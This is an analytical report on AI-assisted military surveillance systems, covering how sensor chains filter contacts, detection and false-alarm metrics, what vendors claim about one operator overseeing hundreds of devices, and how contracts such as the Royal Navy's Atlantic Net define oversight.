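# AI surveillance systems for navies and armies, and how far one operator can oversee them

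## How an AI surveillance system works and where people fit in

AI surveillance systems for armed forces combine sensors and software to monitor areas too large for people to watch directly, such as a stretch of sea or a front line. The sensors may be satellites, radars, cameras, drones, underwater microphones or optical fibres in the seabed. The software searches what they record and shows a few people the small part that may matter. Some of the companies that sell these systems to navies and armies say that one person can supervise hundreds of devices. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "supervise" means, and therefore on what the software does before anyone looks at a screen.

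In this report, a contact is anything a sensor picks up, before anyone knows whether it matters. An alert is a contact that the software has flagged for a person's attention. The operator receives the alerts and checks, passes on or dismisses them. The commander has the authority to act on what the operator reports.

### One ship, from the seabed to the commander

In an invented example, a power cable crosses the floor of the North Sea. A 100-metre cargo ship has been anchored near it since the previous day. Its crew have switched off its transponder for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio system most ships use to broadcast their identity and position. Shortly after two in the morning, the ship gets under way with its anchor dragging and heads for the cable. A nine-metre fishing boat is working nearby. The navy responsible for these waters has a satellite, an underwater glider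 with a microphone, and an optical fibre that runs alongside the cable.

The satellite passed over twice before any of this happened. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues, 2026) describes how a real satellite, CogniSAT-6, handles such a pair of passes. After the first, it sends down every ship its onboard software found. Before comparing the second image with the first, the software drops vessels below a set length and any outside the area both images cover. It then pairs up the rest by position and size and sends down only the ships it could not pair, because the purpose is to report movement and a paired ship has not moved. This reduces gigabytes of data to kilobytes, which matters on a small satellite with a slow radio link. In the invented case, the second message therefore leaves out the cargo ship,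 which was still at anchor, and the fishing boat, which is too short.

Once the ship moves, the fibre picks it up. An instrument at one end sends laser pulses down the glass and measures how the returning light shifts as sound stretches the fibre. *Vessel Detection and Localization Using Distributed Acoustic Sensing* (Ramirez-Torres, Macias-Guarasa and colleagues, 2025) analyses ten days of recordings from a 28-kilometre cable off Zeebrugge in Belgium. The cable had 2,774 sensing points, each read 3,125 times a second. The software removes spikes, keeps only frequencies between 4 and 98 hertz, and cuts out a narrow band around 50 hertz where a constant hum would mask everything else. It then reduces each ten seconds of data from 250 neighbouring points, about 7.8 million readings, to 100 numbers, each giving the average energy in one frequency band.

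The detection step turns those numbers into a yes or a no. A trained model classifies whether any vessel is within 1,000 metres, and a majority vote over five overlapping stretches of signal, 90 seconds in all, makes the answer more stable. People chose the distance. Ramirez-Torres and colleagues cite a Spanish cable company that starts closer tracking at that range, and it also suited their data. A ship at 1,100 metres therefore counts as a "no", although the fibre visibly responded to ships more than three kilometres away. At 10.2 knots, the average speed in the recordings, a ship heading straight for the cable covers the last 1,000 metres in a little over three minutes, and the vote may take up part of that time.

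Once a vessel has been detected, a classifier can use sound from the glider's microphone to label its type. *Lightweight Underwater Acoustic Vessel Classification for Embedded Deployment* (Soti, Sone and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that runs on a tiny hobbyist computer, since limited power and bandwidth may make it impractical to send recordings from far offshore. The program reduces five seconds of sound to 256 numbers and assigns one of five labels, four for groups of vessels and one for background noise. It labelled 98.88% of 445 test clips correctly, but Soti and colleagues could not check whether clips from the same recording appeared in both the training and the test data, which would inflate the score. There is no label for a dragging anchor, so the program will give its sound one of the five. An operator who doubts a label may be unable to listen to the original sound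 until the glider is recovered. *Ocean drones enabling long-term earthquake monitoring in target zones* draws on 52 glider campaigns off Brazil in which the satellite link could not carry the raw sound, so it stayed on board until recovery every 30 to 60 days.

Next, the software combines sources. *Satellite Imagery and AI* (Beukema, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) describes Skylight, a free ship-monitoring service that matches ships in satellite images with AIS broadcasts from the same waters and marks unmatched ships in red. The cargo ship would stand out at this point. But other rules remove detections. Skylight's night-lights model leaves out those under cloud, and all its models suppress those that coincide with known marine structures such as wind turbines. Beukema and colleagues chose these rules because their users cannot afford to burn fuel chasing ships that do not exist, and accept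 some missed ships in return. A navy guarding the cable to a wind farm might well prefer to investigate more false detections and miss fewer ships.

The last automatic step ranks what is left. Nordic Warden is a real counterpart to the invented system. The Joint Expeditionary Force, a group of ten northern European countries, activated it after damage to the Estlink2 cable in the Baltic. According to the UK Government's January 2025 announcement, *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system*, the software uses AIS and other data to calculate the risk from each vessel that enters one of 22 areas of interest, and sends a warning to member nations and NATO allies if it finds a risk. Officials have also entered specific ships from Russia's sanctions-evading "shadow fleet" into the system in advance. The result therefore depends partly on which areas and ships people chose.

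The operator first becomes involved at this point, when the screen shows, for example, an unidentified cargo vessel 900 metres from the cable, with no AIS signal and a high risk rating. The operator can ask for another sensor, dismiss the alert, or pass it to the commander, who may radio the ship, send an aircraft or order a boarding. Skylight supplies a small crop of the image around every detection so that users can judge whether it is a ship. This helps them catch false alerts but not missed vessels such as the fishing boat, because the software makes no crop of a vessel it has dropped, and the operator sees only what the alerts show.

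### Detection rate, false alarm rate and precision

Three measures describe how good the alerts are. Suppose the sensors register 1,000 contacts near the cable in a month, and 100 of them are real targets, meaning vessels the navy would want to know about.

| | Real targets | Harmless contacts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software raises an alert | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Software stays silent | 20 | 855 | 875 |
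| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of real targets that the software flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Engineers often call it recall. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless contacts that the software flags by mistake, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real targets, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Even with a 5% false alarm rate, more than a third of the alerts this operator receives are wrong. Stricter settings would usually raise precision, but the software would miss some of the 80 targets it now flags.

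Ramirez-Torres and colleagues report almost the same two rates from the North Sea, a detection rate of 80.11% and a false alarm rate of about 4.8%, but a higher precision of 88.84%. Precision drops as real targets become rarer, and theirs were more common. Their figures imply that a vessel was within 1,000 metres about a third of the time, whereas one contact in ten in the table is a real target. They also score short slices of time rather than whole ships, so a ship that the model misses in one slice may still be detected in the next. They count any vessel near the cable as a real target, even if it is harmless, so a navy interested only in sabotage would have to reclassify nearly all of those correct detections as false alarms.

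### In the loop, on the loop, and decision support

Military writers usually describe human involvement by its place in a "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The human is "out of the loop" when a weapon selects and engages targets with no further human intervention. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces the idea of a human in the loop to a 2012 US Defense Department definition, under which a human must select and authorise the specific targets a weapon engages. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the subject notes that the American categories depend on the person's role, not on how sophisticated the machine is.

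A chain like the one above contains several loops. *Principles into Practice*, which discusses British policy on military AI, warns that a claim about human involvement can mislead unless the speaker defines the loop. In the cable case, somebody set the minimum vessel length, but nobody approves or watches each decision to drop a vessel that is too short. If the warning goes out automatically while staff at headquarters look on, they are on the loop at most. The boarding needs the commander's order, so a human is in the loop at that step. A supplier could truthfully say that a human is in the loop, meaning the boarding, and a buyer could think this covers the whole chain.

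Most surveillance software is not a weapon under any of these headings. It is decision support, which informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) separates software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets, and finds the second more fraught because it lets people hand over the choice of whom to attack. This gives some support for leaving systems that only watch out of arguments about force. But the paper also says that an intelligence platform that sends notifications of possible threats can become "a core contributor to kinetic strikes", and that both kinds of software can make the same mistake.

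In the cable case, the software narrows what the commander can sensibly choose without recommending anything. An alert at 900 metres leaves the commander under three minutes at average speed, which rules out an aircraft half an hour away and makes a warning shot from a nearby patrol ship look more reasonable than it would have at three kilometres. The label and the risk score arrive before the commander has formed any view, and Wood and colleagues expect such framing to contribute to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. A commander who considers the danger to bystanders will also be relying on a display that does not show the fishing boat.

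A length threshold works the same way on every contact, every night, so one poor setting hides the same sort of boat each time. Human lookouts also filter what they see, and do it badly when tired, but not in this uniform way. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), similarly places decision support "upstream of the use of force", where it shapes how forces plan attacks and anticipate harm. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) also includes simple analytic tools, which only aggregate data and detect patterns, on the spectrum of systems that shape how people decide. The ICRC holds that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. Advocates of "meaningful human control" want those humans to have the information, time and power to shape the decision, not just formally approve it.

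### Running the sensors, checking the alerts, auditing the system

People use the word "oversight" for at least three jobs, and "one operator, hundreds of devices" is a different claim about each of them.

Running the sensors means keeping them in place, working and pointed the right way. *Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders* (Darvariu, Reed and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine for gliders that collect ocean data. Each glider surfaces every few hours, floats for five to ten minutes while it sends data and receives instructions, then dives out of contact. Pilots ashore study currents, weather and progress to choose the next heading. They cannot attend every surfacing for months on end, and when they miss one the glider continues on its old instructions. Even so, piloting accounts for about 18% of the cost of a campaign. Darvariu and colleagues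 had a planning program do the navigation in two North Sea deployments, which totalled about three months and 1,000 kilometres. Automation like this could well raise fan-out, the number of vehicles or sensors that one person can supervise without performance falling, but only for steering, because it does not reduce the number of alerts the gliders send.

The operator checks the alerts. Marine biologists do similar work when they monitor whales. In *Slocum Gliders Provide Accurate Near Real-Time Estimates of Baleen Whale Presence* (Baumgartner, Bonnell and colleagues, 2020), analysts review the detection information that gliders send ashore before anyone treats a detection as a whale. The operator's workload depends on the number of alerts, so it grows with each added sensor unless the software flags a smaller share of contacts.

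Auditing means checking, over weeks and months, whether the system still performs as its buyers think it does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates this from the operator's work. Real-time oversight means correcting single outputs, systemic oversight means looking for trends across many outputs, which leads to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight means enforcing regulations and contracts. One person can hold more than one of these roles. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital where one overseer monitors the system's technical functions in aggregate while doctors judge individual results.

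Operators and auditors need different information. An operator can calculate precision from a tally of good and bad alerts. The tally can't give the detection rate, because it omits missed ships, or the false alarm rate, because it omits the harmless contacts that the software rightly ignored. To measure those rates, an auditor needs an independent record of what was out there. Ramirez-Torres and colleagues used AIS positions, which is sensible and probably the best record available. But AIS covers only ships that broadcast, so it omits ships with their transponders off, which a cable's owner has most reason to fear.

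User feedback has a similar blind spot. At Skylight, specialists try out new models for months before release, and Beukema and colleagues then rely mainly on users to report when performance slips. After release, the team discovered that the northern lights, new wind turbines in the North Sea and floating seaweed in the Caribbean were all causing the models to detect ships that weren't there. Users can see such false alarms on their screens, but they will seldom know to report a ship that the models missed.

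## What the companies sell and what they claim for a single operator

Helsing, a German defence company, sells navies an underwater listening system made up of SG-1 Fathom gliders and Lura, software that identifies the sounds they record. It says one person can run hundreds of the gliders at once. Makers of comparable products for cameras, satellites and battlefield sensors mostly avoid giving a number. Havoc (formerly HavocAI), an American maker of robot boats, says one person can run thousands.

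### Underwater listening

A Fathom is just under two metres long and weighs 60 kilograms. Helsing's product page, *SG-1 + Lura Underwater Autonomous Mass*, lists a speed of one to two knots and an endurance of three months. The Fathom is a glider, so it has no propeller. It makes itself slightly heavier or lighter than the water, and its wings turn the sinking and rising into forward motion, which takes little energy and makes very little noise. But it can't follow even a slow cargo ship. It has to be near the ship's route already, which partly explains why Helsing wants hundreds of them in the water.

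A ship's engines, gears and propeller produce a pattern of sound that a trained sonar analyst can recognise. Lura recognises these patterns using what Helsing calls a large acoustic model. The company likens it to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, but trained on decades of underwater recordings instead of text. Helsing has said little else about the design. According to Naval Technology (2025), Helsing spent 18 months working with the Royal Navy on the model's acoustic data. Helsing says Lura can tell apart individual ships of the same class, whereas the small classifier that Soti and colleagues built had only four labels for vessels.

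Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a submerged glider can't send its recordings. Lura therefore runs on board, classifying sounds during the dive, and the glider transmits a limited set of data when it surfaces. The gliders don't signal to one another underwater, because the noise could give them away. Amelia Gould, who runs Helsing's maritime business, told Naval Technology that customers can have underwater communications if they accept the loss of secrecy. Several gliders together can fix the position of a sound by triangulation, but if the gliders stay silent underwater, this has to wait until at least two have surfaced and reported.

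Helsing (2025) launched the system on 13 May 2025. The company said a single operator at a naval headquarters can "task and monitor" hundreds of gliders, at 10% of the cost of crewed anti-submarine patrols. It also said Lura works up to 40 times faster than human operators and detects sounds ten times quieter than other AI models can.

The speed claim refers to identifying a sound. If an analyst took ten minutes to identify a sound in a recording, Lura would take 15 seconds. The navy still doesn't get the answer until the glider surfaces, and the research gliders that Darvariu and colleagues describe surface only every few hours. If a glider surfaced every four hours, the average wait would be two hours, and a ship at ten knots would travel 20 nautical miles in that time. A glider that surfaced as soon as it detected something would report much sooner, but it would be somewhat less well hidden.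 Helsing promises reports in "near real time" without giving an interval.

"Ten times quieter" is hard to interpret because Helsing names neither the rival models nor the unit. It could mean a tenth of the sound intensity, which is a difference of 10 decibels, or a tenth of the sound pressure, which is a difference of 20. If sound spread evenly in all directions, a 10-decibel difference would let a glider detect a given ship from about three times as far away, and a 20-decibel difference from ten times as far.

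Gould also gave journalists an accuracy figure, which Naval Technology reported in May as "up to 90%" and Fiorenza (2025), in *Helsing offers SG-1 Fathom underwater gliders to increase NATO's maritime situational awareness*, reported in July as 90%. The figure is for classification, so it gives neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate. Gould also estimated that 5% of the related data is military. As a hypothetical example, if 5% of contacts at sea were also military and Lura classified 90% of both military and civilian contacts correctly, then out of 1,000 contacts it would flag 45 of the 50 military ones and 95 of the 950 civilian ones. About two in three alerts would be wrong. Lura may do far better than this on the sounds that navies care about, but the accuracy figure alone doesn't show whether it does.

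Helsing does not say what area, period or mix of ships and aircraft it used for the cost comparison. Army Recognition describes the gliders as cueing frigates and attack submarines, not replacing them, so a navy would still have to pay for forces to respond to alerts. Using a single operator probably contributes little to the saving. Piloting made up about 18% of the cost of the research campaigns that Darvariu and colleagues describe, so most of a 90% saving would have to come from using gliders in place of warships.

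Little has been published about the test conditions. Helsing demonstrated the system at Portsmouth naval base to a select audience of users and industry partners. Naval News' *Helsing unveils Lura and SG-1 Fathom* gives the date as 9 May 2025. Gould would not name the classes of ship that Lura had told apart, because the trials were sensitive. *Helsing to produce SG-1 Fathom underwater glider at UK Resilience Factory* (Rozouvan, 2025) lists tests at a British underwater range in Scotland, in the Western Approaches to the English Channel and off Western Australia, but gives no results. The tests at sea began in the third quarter of 2025, after Helsing had announced its figures.

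### Cameras on ships and aircraft

SEA.AI has made camera systems for vessels since 2018. They combine optical and thermal cameras with software that the company trained on more than 18 million labelled objects at sea. For each contact, the software gives a type, a bearing, an estimated range and a risk rating. SEA.AI's *AI in Maritime Surveillance* says the software detects things that radar and AIS miss, such as small inflatables and debris, and classifies vessels more accurately than people watching a screen. The company gives no figures for that comparison and makes no claim about how many cameras one person can supervise.

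Overwatch Imaging, an Oregon company, automates the work of an aircraft's camera operator. Its Automated Sensor Operator software runs on a small computer wired between the camera and the operator's workstation. Greg Davis, the company's founder, says in *Overwatch Imaging's ASO Software Integrates AI with Sensors* (Burgess, 2026) that the software takes control of the camera, searches and alerts the crew "when there's something to see". Because it connects the way a crew member would, nobody has to modify the aircraft's mission computer.

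The defence manufacturer L3Harris sells this software with its own cameras. Its *From Payload to Platform* (2026) describes aircraft that carry several sensors but whose crews have time to use only one properly. With the software, all the sensors can search at once. After each detection, the camera zooms in for a close-up and the search pattern continues. The operator then "manages the mission" and decides on "validated detections", which the software has already checked using a test the operator didn't set.

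L3Harris publishes more about operating conditions than most of its competitors. It reports reliable detection at altitudes up to 30,000 feet, speeds above 200 knots and ranges beyond 130 nautical miles, and quotes an unnamed operator who saw the software find vessels from 7 metres to more than 200 metres long. It does not say at what range the software can detect each size of vessel, and a tanker is much easier to detect at 130 nautical miles than a 7-metre boat. It also gives no detection rate or false alarm rate to support its statement that a vessel is "never lost".

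### Satellite monitoring

Vantor sells a satellite monitoring service called Sentry. Nasir's *How artificial intelligence can help countries cut through the fog of war* reports that the company was called Maxar Intelligence until October 2025. When Maxar launched Sentry in June 2025, it said the service could monitor hundreds of sites around the world, and thousands of square kilometres of ocean at once. That is a small part of the ocean. A square 60 kilometres on each side covers 3,600 square kilometres, and the oceans cover more than 360 million.

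Much of what Sentry automates is scheduling. Satellites follow fixed orbits, so somebody has to decide which one should photograph what, and when. Sentry schedules these photographs across commercial and government satellites. It can also use one sensor to direct another, which Vantor's *Product Overview* calls tipping and cueing. For example, if a radar satellite found a ship that matched no AIS broadcast, the software would order a high-resolution photograph of it. Sentry also stores a "fingerprint" of each vessel's appearance so that it can recognise the vessel later, even if the vessel's transponder is off.

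ExecutiveBiz, which covered Vantor's partnership with the maritime data company Windward in 2026, says the step from detection to confirmation happens "without manual intervention". Confirmation here means better evidence that a ship is there. The analyst must still judge whether the ship is doing anything wrong. Maxar cited an earlier project for the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as evidence that the technology works. In that project, it delivered detections of ships, aircraft and vehicles within hours of each image, which is fast enough to follow activity at a shipyard but far too slow for a ship dragging its anchor towards a cable 900 metres away.

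### Software that merges battlefield feeds

Anduril, an American defence company, makes Lattice, software that merges data from Anduril's and other companies' sensors into a single picture. Janes describes a version for land sites that takes data from watchtowers and small drones, alerts operators to intruders, and presents options for responding, including engagement. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which US forces use, is a similar product.

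Anduril (2026) reported on an underwater use of Lattice after Lanternfish, a demonstration event with American, British and Australian technology. A sonar attached to Anduril's Seabed Sentry device detected an underwater drone moving through a channel. Lattice passed the track to the US Navy's command system, and an operator saw it seconds later. Anduril calls this an "operator-free alert system", which is confusing because a Navy operator still received the alert and could act on it. The system removed the need for a person to relay the message by hand. Anduril says the sonar "consistently" detected medium and large underwater drones, but doesn't give the number of runs, misses or false alarms. It also argues that harbours will need defences that respond "at machine speed", which would leave the operator very little time to act.

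TurbineOne's Frontline Perception System runs on soldiers' own phones, laptops and drones, so it keeps working when an enemy jams the network. OODA Loop's *Army's Contract With Startup Will Give Soldiers Battlefield AI* lists a drone-launch site and a concealed troop position as examples of what it can find. Soldiers can build and retune the detection models without writing code. That would help a unit that met a new kind of vehicle, but it could also mean using a model that nobody had tested independently. TurbineOne said in April 2026 that soldiers had "validated" the system in the US Army's 2025 Scarlet Dragon exercises, but it published no scores. According to TurbineOne's *U.S. Army Airborne Forces Employ Edge AI in Current Operations* (2026), deployed American units were using it in the Middle East by July. The company makes claims about speed and volume but does not say how many sensors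 one soldier can oversee.

Helsing also has a battlefield product, Altra. At a London arms fair in September 2025, its co-chief executive Gundbert Scherf said the aim of linking Altra to another company's command software was "less operators and more drones". According to Janes (2025), the partners expect missions to go ten times faster than under the current arrangement, which they described as one operator with one drone, reviewing the imagery after the mission. That baseline is fairly easy to beat, because some of the gain would come just from reviewing the imagery during the flight.

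### Havoc's thousands

HavocAI mostly buys or commissions its hulls and fits them with its own software, sensors and radios. The boats can carry supplies, cameras or weapons. The company's claim about how much one operator can control has changed several times. In 2024 it said that one sailor had controlled "numerous" boats in a US Navy exercise. In a 2025 announcement in SecurityInformed, it said one operator could "command and control thousands". That October, it said more cautiously in The Robot Report's *HavocAI obtains $85M to scale autonomous marine systems* (2025) that one operator could task "hundreds or potentially thousands".

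Havoc (2026) said in a press release that its interface "enables" one operator to command and monitor thousands of craft. In the same release, it said the $100 million it had just raised would help "prove" that one person can supervise that many. The second wording fits the facts better, because Havoc had by then built just over 100 boats, and its software was running on just over 100 boats, aircraft and ground vehicles in all. An operator could have supervised thousands only in a simulation.

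The published demonstrations are much smaller. The company's chief executive, Paul Lwin, told Alumni Ventures, one of its investors, that its first 12 boats spent ten days in a US military exercise. *Naval drone startup HavocAI hopes to build 100-foot robot boat* (Defense One, 2025) describes Lwin showing a reporter a dashboard on which he sent eight boats to search a patch of ocean. Seapower (2026) reported that six boats escorted an army supply ship in the Pacific and responded by themselves to an approaching vessel. The highest number linked to a single operator is 25, in Anderson's *Havoc AI Acquires Two Firms to Forge All-Domain Autonomous Force* (2026), which gives no date, place or task for the demonstration.

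In a Forbes profile, which survives in part as QOSHE's *Meet The Former Burmese Refugee* (2026), Lwin draws a box around some boat icons on a laptop, selects a few settings and clicks a start button, and boats a mile away begin to move. The profile says the technology "theoretically" lets one person control thousands. That is quite believable for this part of the job, because drawing a box around 1,000 icons is no harder than drawing one around ten.

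The operator's job gets harder when boats need attention. Scott Savitz, an engineer at the research organisation RAND, told Defense One that robot boats still have to stay upright, avoid collisions and cope with an enemy trying to disrupt them. If one boat in 100 needed help in a given hour, an operator with 2,000 boats would have 20 problems an hour, or one every three minutes. Lwin acknowledged to Alumni Ventures that with tens of thousands of boats a human "can get very overwhelmed", and gave this as the reason Havoc puts so much work into its interface.

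### What the operator does

The companies use "task", "monitor", "command", "supervise" and "manage" almost interchangeably. Sorting the operator's work into steering, assigning tasks and checking alerts makes the claims easier to compare.

| Product and claimed scale | Steering or pointing | Assigning tasks | Checking alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsing: hundreds of gliders per operator | Software, during the dive | Operator | Operator, share unstated |
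| Havoc: thousands of craft per operator | Software | Operator | Unstated |
| Anduril, Seabed Sentry: no number | None, the sensor sits on the seabed | Unstated | Navy operator |
| L3Harris with Overwatch: several cameras per aircraft | Software | Crew | Crew, after an automatic close-up |
| Maxar, now Vantor: hundreds of sites, analysts unstated | Software books the satellites | Customer picks the areas | Analyst |

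Anduril also sells Lattice for Mission Autonomy, a product for directing groups of vehicles. Defense Advancement's *Anduril Launches Software to Manage Teams of Autonomous Systems* repeats the company's description of "teams" of low-cost machines under the command of "a single human operator". That description covers assigning tasks but doesn't specify how many machines are in a team.

None of these companies says that one person can check every alert from hundreds of devices. Helsing comes nearest, because its product page gives the single operator "mission planning, management and analysis" of a whole group of gliders. Army Recognition lists the duties as planning missions, monitoring the gliders' health and receiving alerts. Whether one person can do this depends on the number of alerts, which Helsing has not published. If 300 gliders each sent one alert a week, and each alert took ten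 minutes to check, the checking would take about seven hours a day, which is manageable. If each glider sent one alert a day, it would take 50 hours a day.

"A single operator" can't literally mean one person, because someone has to be on duty at all hours of a three-month patrol, which takes four or five people working normal weeks. The operator may also not belong to the navy. Helsing offers the gliders for navies to run themselves or as a contracted service. In surveillance as a service, a company owns and runs the sensors and the armed force buys the information, so a company employee could be the one who dismisses an alert.

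### The case for buying

Armed forces collect more data than their staff can look at. Davis, of Overwatch Imaging, told Burgess that the US Navy sometimes doesn't bother to collect data "because they know they can't look at it". SEA.AI says that most maritime monitoring centres can't fully process the data they receive, so they identify threats too late or not at all. Jonathan Atwood, who led a US Army platoon in Kuwait and now runs a sensing company, recalls in Shephard's *Advances in AI sensing technology reshape how UAV operators interpret battlefield data* how confusing it was to receive several radio reports at once. He thinks the volume of data from newer systems has made things worse. All three sources sell products meant to solve this problem. NATO doesn't, but its research centre has also developed software, called Mainsail, that sifts ship traffic for suspicious vessels. Gosselin-Malo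 (2025) reports in *AI company Helsing unveils swarming underwater surveillance drones* that the alliance has tried it out.

Ships are scarce as well. Lwin told Defense One that a destroyer costs around $4 billion and can't go near some islands in the South China Sea without putting 150 people within missile range. A boat that costs $100,000 to build can go there and send back what it detects. In northern Europe the worry is more often cables and pipelines, which run for hundreds of kilometres, and no navy has enough ships to guard them. NATO started a mission called Baltic Sentry to protect them. *"We can no longer afford to be blind"* (Amir, 2026) describes a Danish startup that wants to monitor the seabed by sound.

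On this view, the software should be compared with no surveillance rather than with an attentive human watcher, because nobody is watching most of the sea. A glider that misses one submarine in three still finds the other two, which would otherwise have passed unnoticed. This is a good argument for waters that now have no surveillance at all, and it holds even if the software isn't very accurate.

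But somebody has to be free to respond. Surveillance produces false alarms that an unwatched sea does not, and a navy with three patrol ships that sends one to a false alarm has only two left for everything else. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Helsing's cost claim, which compares gliders with crewed patrols. If a navy adds gliders to its patrols, it gets more coverage but spends more. If it cuts patrols to pay for the gliders, the sea was already being watched, and the gliders have to be compared with the crews they replaced. A screen with no alerts may also reassure a commander in a way that having no screen would not, even though the software may have missed something.

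SEA.AI warns its customers that operator complacency is "a real and documented risk" wherever automation is heavy. It says that after a system has performed reliably for a long time, people disengage from monitoring it and become less able to step in. The company's answer is software that supports human judgement and leaves the decision with the operator. This is sensible but incomplete, because an operator can keep full authority over a system and still stop paying attention to it, especially if it has been right for months. SEA.AI also recommends training staff in what the system can't do, and warns that fog, rain, glare and waves can degrade what the sensors pick up. L3Harris mentions fatigue only as a weakness of people searching by hand, and describes its automated camera as "a second set of eyes that never fatigues and never looks away".

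## What the contracts say about who watches and who decides

Armed forces buy surveillance systems in three main ways. They can own the equipment and run it themselves, license software for their own people to use, or buy surveillance as a service from a company that owns the sensors. The choice affects who employs the operator and who can change the software that selects what the operator sees.

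### Three ways to buy

A navy that owns and runs its gliders also employs the operator, but changing the software is harder. To retrain a detection model, engineers need the legal right to modify it and a well-labelled set of recordings. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines the Pentagon's rules for buying software. Under those rules, programme offices are supposed to plan early for the rights to use and modify what they buy. They don't have to document where the training data came from or how carefully people labelled it, so an office could have the necessary rights and still be unable to retrain the model.

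Under a software licence, the force still employs the operator, but the supplier normally writes the updates. An update can change which contacts become alerts without changing how the screen looks. A buyer can guard against this in the contract. Lugo and Davis cite a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office that supports testing on the agency's own data, performance standards that a new version must meet before use, and the ability to return to the old version.

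When an armed force buys surveillance as a service, the company employs the people who run the sensors and controls the software that processes the sensor data. Either the company or the armed force may employ the operator. The contract determines whether the company has to tell the armed force about a new model or a changed threshold.

| | Force-run equipment | Licensed software | Surveillance as a service |
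|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The Royal Navy's planned uncrewed vessels | TurbineOne's software on soldiers' phones | Atlantic Net |
| Who runs the sensors | The force | The force | The company |
| Who employs the operator | The force | The force | The company or the force |
| Who can change the software | The force, if it has the rights and the data; otherwise the manufacturer | The supplier, apart from what users can retune | The company, within the contract |

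### Atlantic Net

Atlantic Net is the Royal Navy's plan to buy submarine detection as a service, mainly in the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, a chokepoint for Russian submarines heading into the Atlantic. The navy has few ships and aircraft suited to hunting these submarines, and in February 2025 it presented a two-phase plan, Project Cabot, to address the shortage. The Royal Navy's *Project CABOT* (2025), a single slide, describes Atlantic Net as the first phase, in which an industry partner would supply the service. In the second phase, the navy would own and operate uncrewed vessels, the Type 92 on the surface and the Type 93 underwater. Naval News' *UK sets out Project CABOT ambition to deploy autonomous ASW screen* (2025) gives 2030 as the target for moving to the second phase.

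The Ministry of Defence outlined the project to companies in an early notice that month. It published another notice, *Project Cabot* (Ministry of Defence, 2025), on 30 May 2025 to tell them that a tender was coming. The ministry estimated the contract's value at £20 million before tax. The contract would run from September 2025 to January 2030, with a possible extension to 2032.

The tender notice, *ATLANTIC NET* (Ministry of Defence, 2025), followed on 15 October. It had two lots, one for one or more "commercial mission partners" to provide the service and another for a pool of suppliers that had not won that role but offered something the navy might want later. Quality counted for 70% of the score and price for 30%. The ministry entered the value as £1 including tax, evidently a placeholder. The purchase is exempt from the Procurement Act 2023 on defence, intelligence and national security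 grounds, and the ministry shared the full terms only with companies that registered an interest. Some of this secrecy is justified, since publishing a detection rate would also help submarine crews trying to avoid the network.

In a written answer to Parliament in January, *Seabed* (Pollard, 2026), Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, said that the ministry had assessed 26 compliant proposals after six months of talks with about 327 companies. In a second answer in March, *Unmanned Marine Systems* (Pollard, 2026), he said that the navy had cut the 26 to five and spent £5.6 million over three months developing and testing the claims of those five. The government did not name them, but Scott (2026), in *UK set to decide Atlantic Net mission partner*, reported from industry sources that Anduril, Babcock, Helsing, TKMS and "Ocean Affinity", presumably a misprint for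 Ocean Infinity, led the consortia.

The winner was Ocean Infinity, which surveys the seabed for energy companies using robotic vessels and ships with small crews. On 10 November 2026, in *£90 million investment for new drones and sensors to protect undersea cables* (Ministry of Defence, 2026), the ministry announced a framework with Ocean Infinity Solutions, based in Hampshire. A framework sets the terms for later orders, and the ministry said this one would "pave the way for" £90 million of investment. Forces News' *Atlantic Net* (2026) calls it a £90 million contract, which suggests a firmer commitment than the ministry's wording does. The role of Ocean Infinity's own 14 vessels was still undefined on the day of the announcement, according to The Maritime Executive's *Royal Navy Picks Ocean Infinity to Set Up "Atlantic Net" Sub-Hunting System* (2026).

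The start date has slipped. In spring 2026, Scott reported that the aim was to have a first service running by the end of the year. In November, the head of the navy, General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, promised it "within months", while Pollard said it would be operational from 2027 (Allison, 2026, *UK Atlantic Net sub-hunting network to go live within months*). According to Forces News, the navy plans to declare a "minimum deployable capability" in September 2027 and to cover three times the initial area by February 2028. Forces News does not give the size of the initial area.

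### What "naval oversight" covers

The May and October notices both call the arrangement "contractor owned, contractor operated, naval oversight", which the ministry shortens to COCONO. The company owns the vessels and sensors, and its staff run them under the navy's oversight. In the United States, DSIAC's *Aligning the Navy's Fleet Experimentation With Capability Development*, from a Pentagon information centre, argues that using contractor-owned, contractor-operated services in fleet experiments can speed up the US Navy's formal programmes. The British phrase adds "naval oversight", but neither notice defines that term. It could mean a sailor who checks every alert, or an official who reads a monthly performance report.

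The May notice gives more detail about the path from sensor to decision. "Acoustic data, triaged by AI/ML algorithms" would go to a secure Remote Operations Centre "for analysis by RN staff", so the person checking what the software had flagged would work for the navy. The ministry did not specify whether "triaged" meant that the software would rank all the data or discard some of it, who would set the thresholds, or whether navy analysts could go back to sound that the software had passed over. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Atlantic Bastion* (2025) describes the centre as run by the navy, which is a natural reading, although the notice specifies only who does the analysis.

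In October, the ministry described a service "providing information direct to the Maritime Operational Commander ashore to inform decision making". This time it did not mention algorithms, an operations centre or navy analysts. It also called what the navy receives "information" instead of "acoustic data".

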